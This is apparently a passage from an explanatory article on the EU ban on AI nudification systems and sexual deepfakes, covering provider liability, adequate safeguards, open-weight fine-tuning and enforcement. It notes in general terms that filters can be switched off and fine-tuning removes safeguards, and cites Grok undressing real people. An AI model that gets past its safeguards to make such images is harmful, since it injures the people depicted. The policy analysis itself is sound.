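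Both prohibitions apply to providers, who put a system on the EU market or into service, and to deployers, who use one. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the legal text, describes two ways a provider can break the law. The simpler one is to offer a system, such as a nudify app, whose purpose is to make the prohibited material.

The other can apply to any general-purpose generator. The provider is liable if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the prohibited material from the system without "significant technical modification", and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about. A generator is therefore not illegal just because it can draw nudity, but one that undresses real people in response to plain requests, as Grok did, probably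 would be.

A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make the prohibited material, not if the system produces it by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so criminal law and other national laws apply to a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate at home.

### Which safeguards are enough

The regulation's introductory text lists measures that providers could use, including cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and responding to complaints. Providers don't have to adopt every one. Their measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material, including when users try to get around the measures in foreseeable ways.

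The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. OpenAI's Sunburst model showed an unsafe picture for about 0.5% of hostile sexual prompts, but that figure alone isn't enough to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A fixed percentage would be easy to game, because the result depends so much on which prompts the tester chooses. Still, critics can fairly object that a company facing a large fine should know what standard it has to meet. Regulators could instead require a shared set of tests and update it as users find new ways around the safeguards. The European Commission could make the standard more specific in its guidelines, which are in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

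For open-weight models, developers' obligations depend heavily on the meaning of "significant technical modification", which the articles don't define. Switching off a separate output filter takes moments and hardly seems significant. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the model itself, but it took only minutes in the experiments on children and glasses, and people can download add-on weights that someone else has already trained. If all fine-tuning counts as significant, developers can largely ignore one of the main ways people misuse their models. If none of it does, few open-weight image generators could comply, because no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. A sensible definition would depend on how much skill, data and computing the change requires.

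When users get around a safeguard, the regulation requires only a response that is reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. For a model released for download, the provider might correct the next version and warn the sites that host the old one.

Another objection is that the ban will lead companies to block lawful adult content. Under the regulation, the prohibition covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent. This protects adult material in principle, but a filter can't determine whether someone consented, so the easiest way for a general-purpose provider to comply is to refuse all realistic nudity, as many already do. Services intended for intimate images of real people should instead have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Sora's identity check suggests that this is technically possible, though a service would also have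 to record what the person had agreed to.

The EU prohibition on CSAM allows legitimate testing only where national law provides a defence for it. The regulation itself creates no such defence, so a developer may be able to test for CSAM in one member state but not in another.

### Enforcing the ban

National authorities and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible for most systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on. This should include Grok's website and app, which AI Forensics had said the Digital Services Act did not cover. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, starting with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of those platforms.

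According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Such a fine could hurt a large developer but may not deter an anonymous site operator with no office or assets in Europe.

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that users of nudify services need only an email address to sign up and get their first few pictures free. Closing one site may achieve little if its operator can reopen under another name. The Commission has therefore also turned to the companies that lead people to these tools. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from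 spreading.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day into the ban is too early to judge enforcement, but repeating the count in six months would be a useful test.
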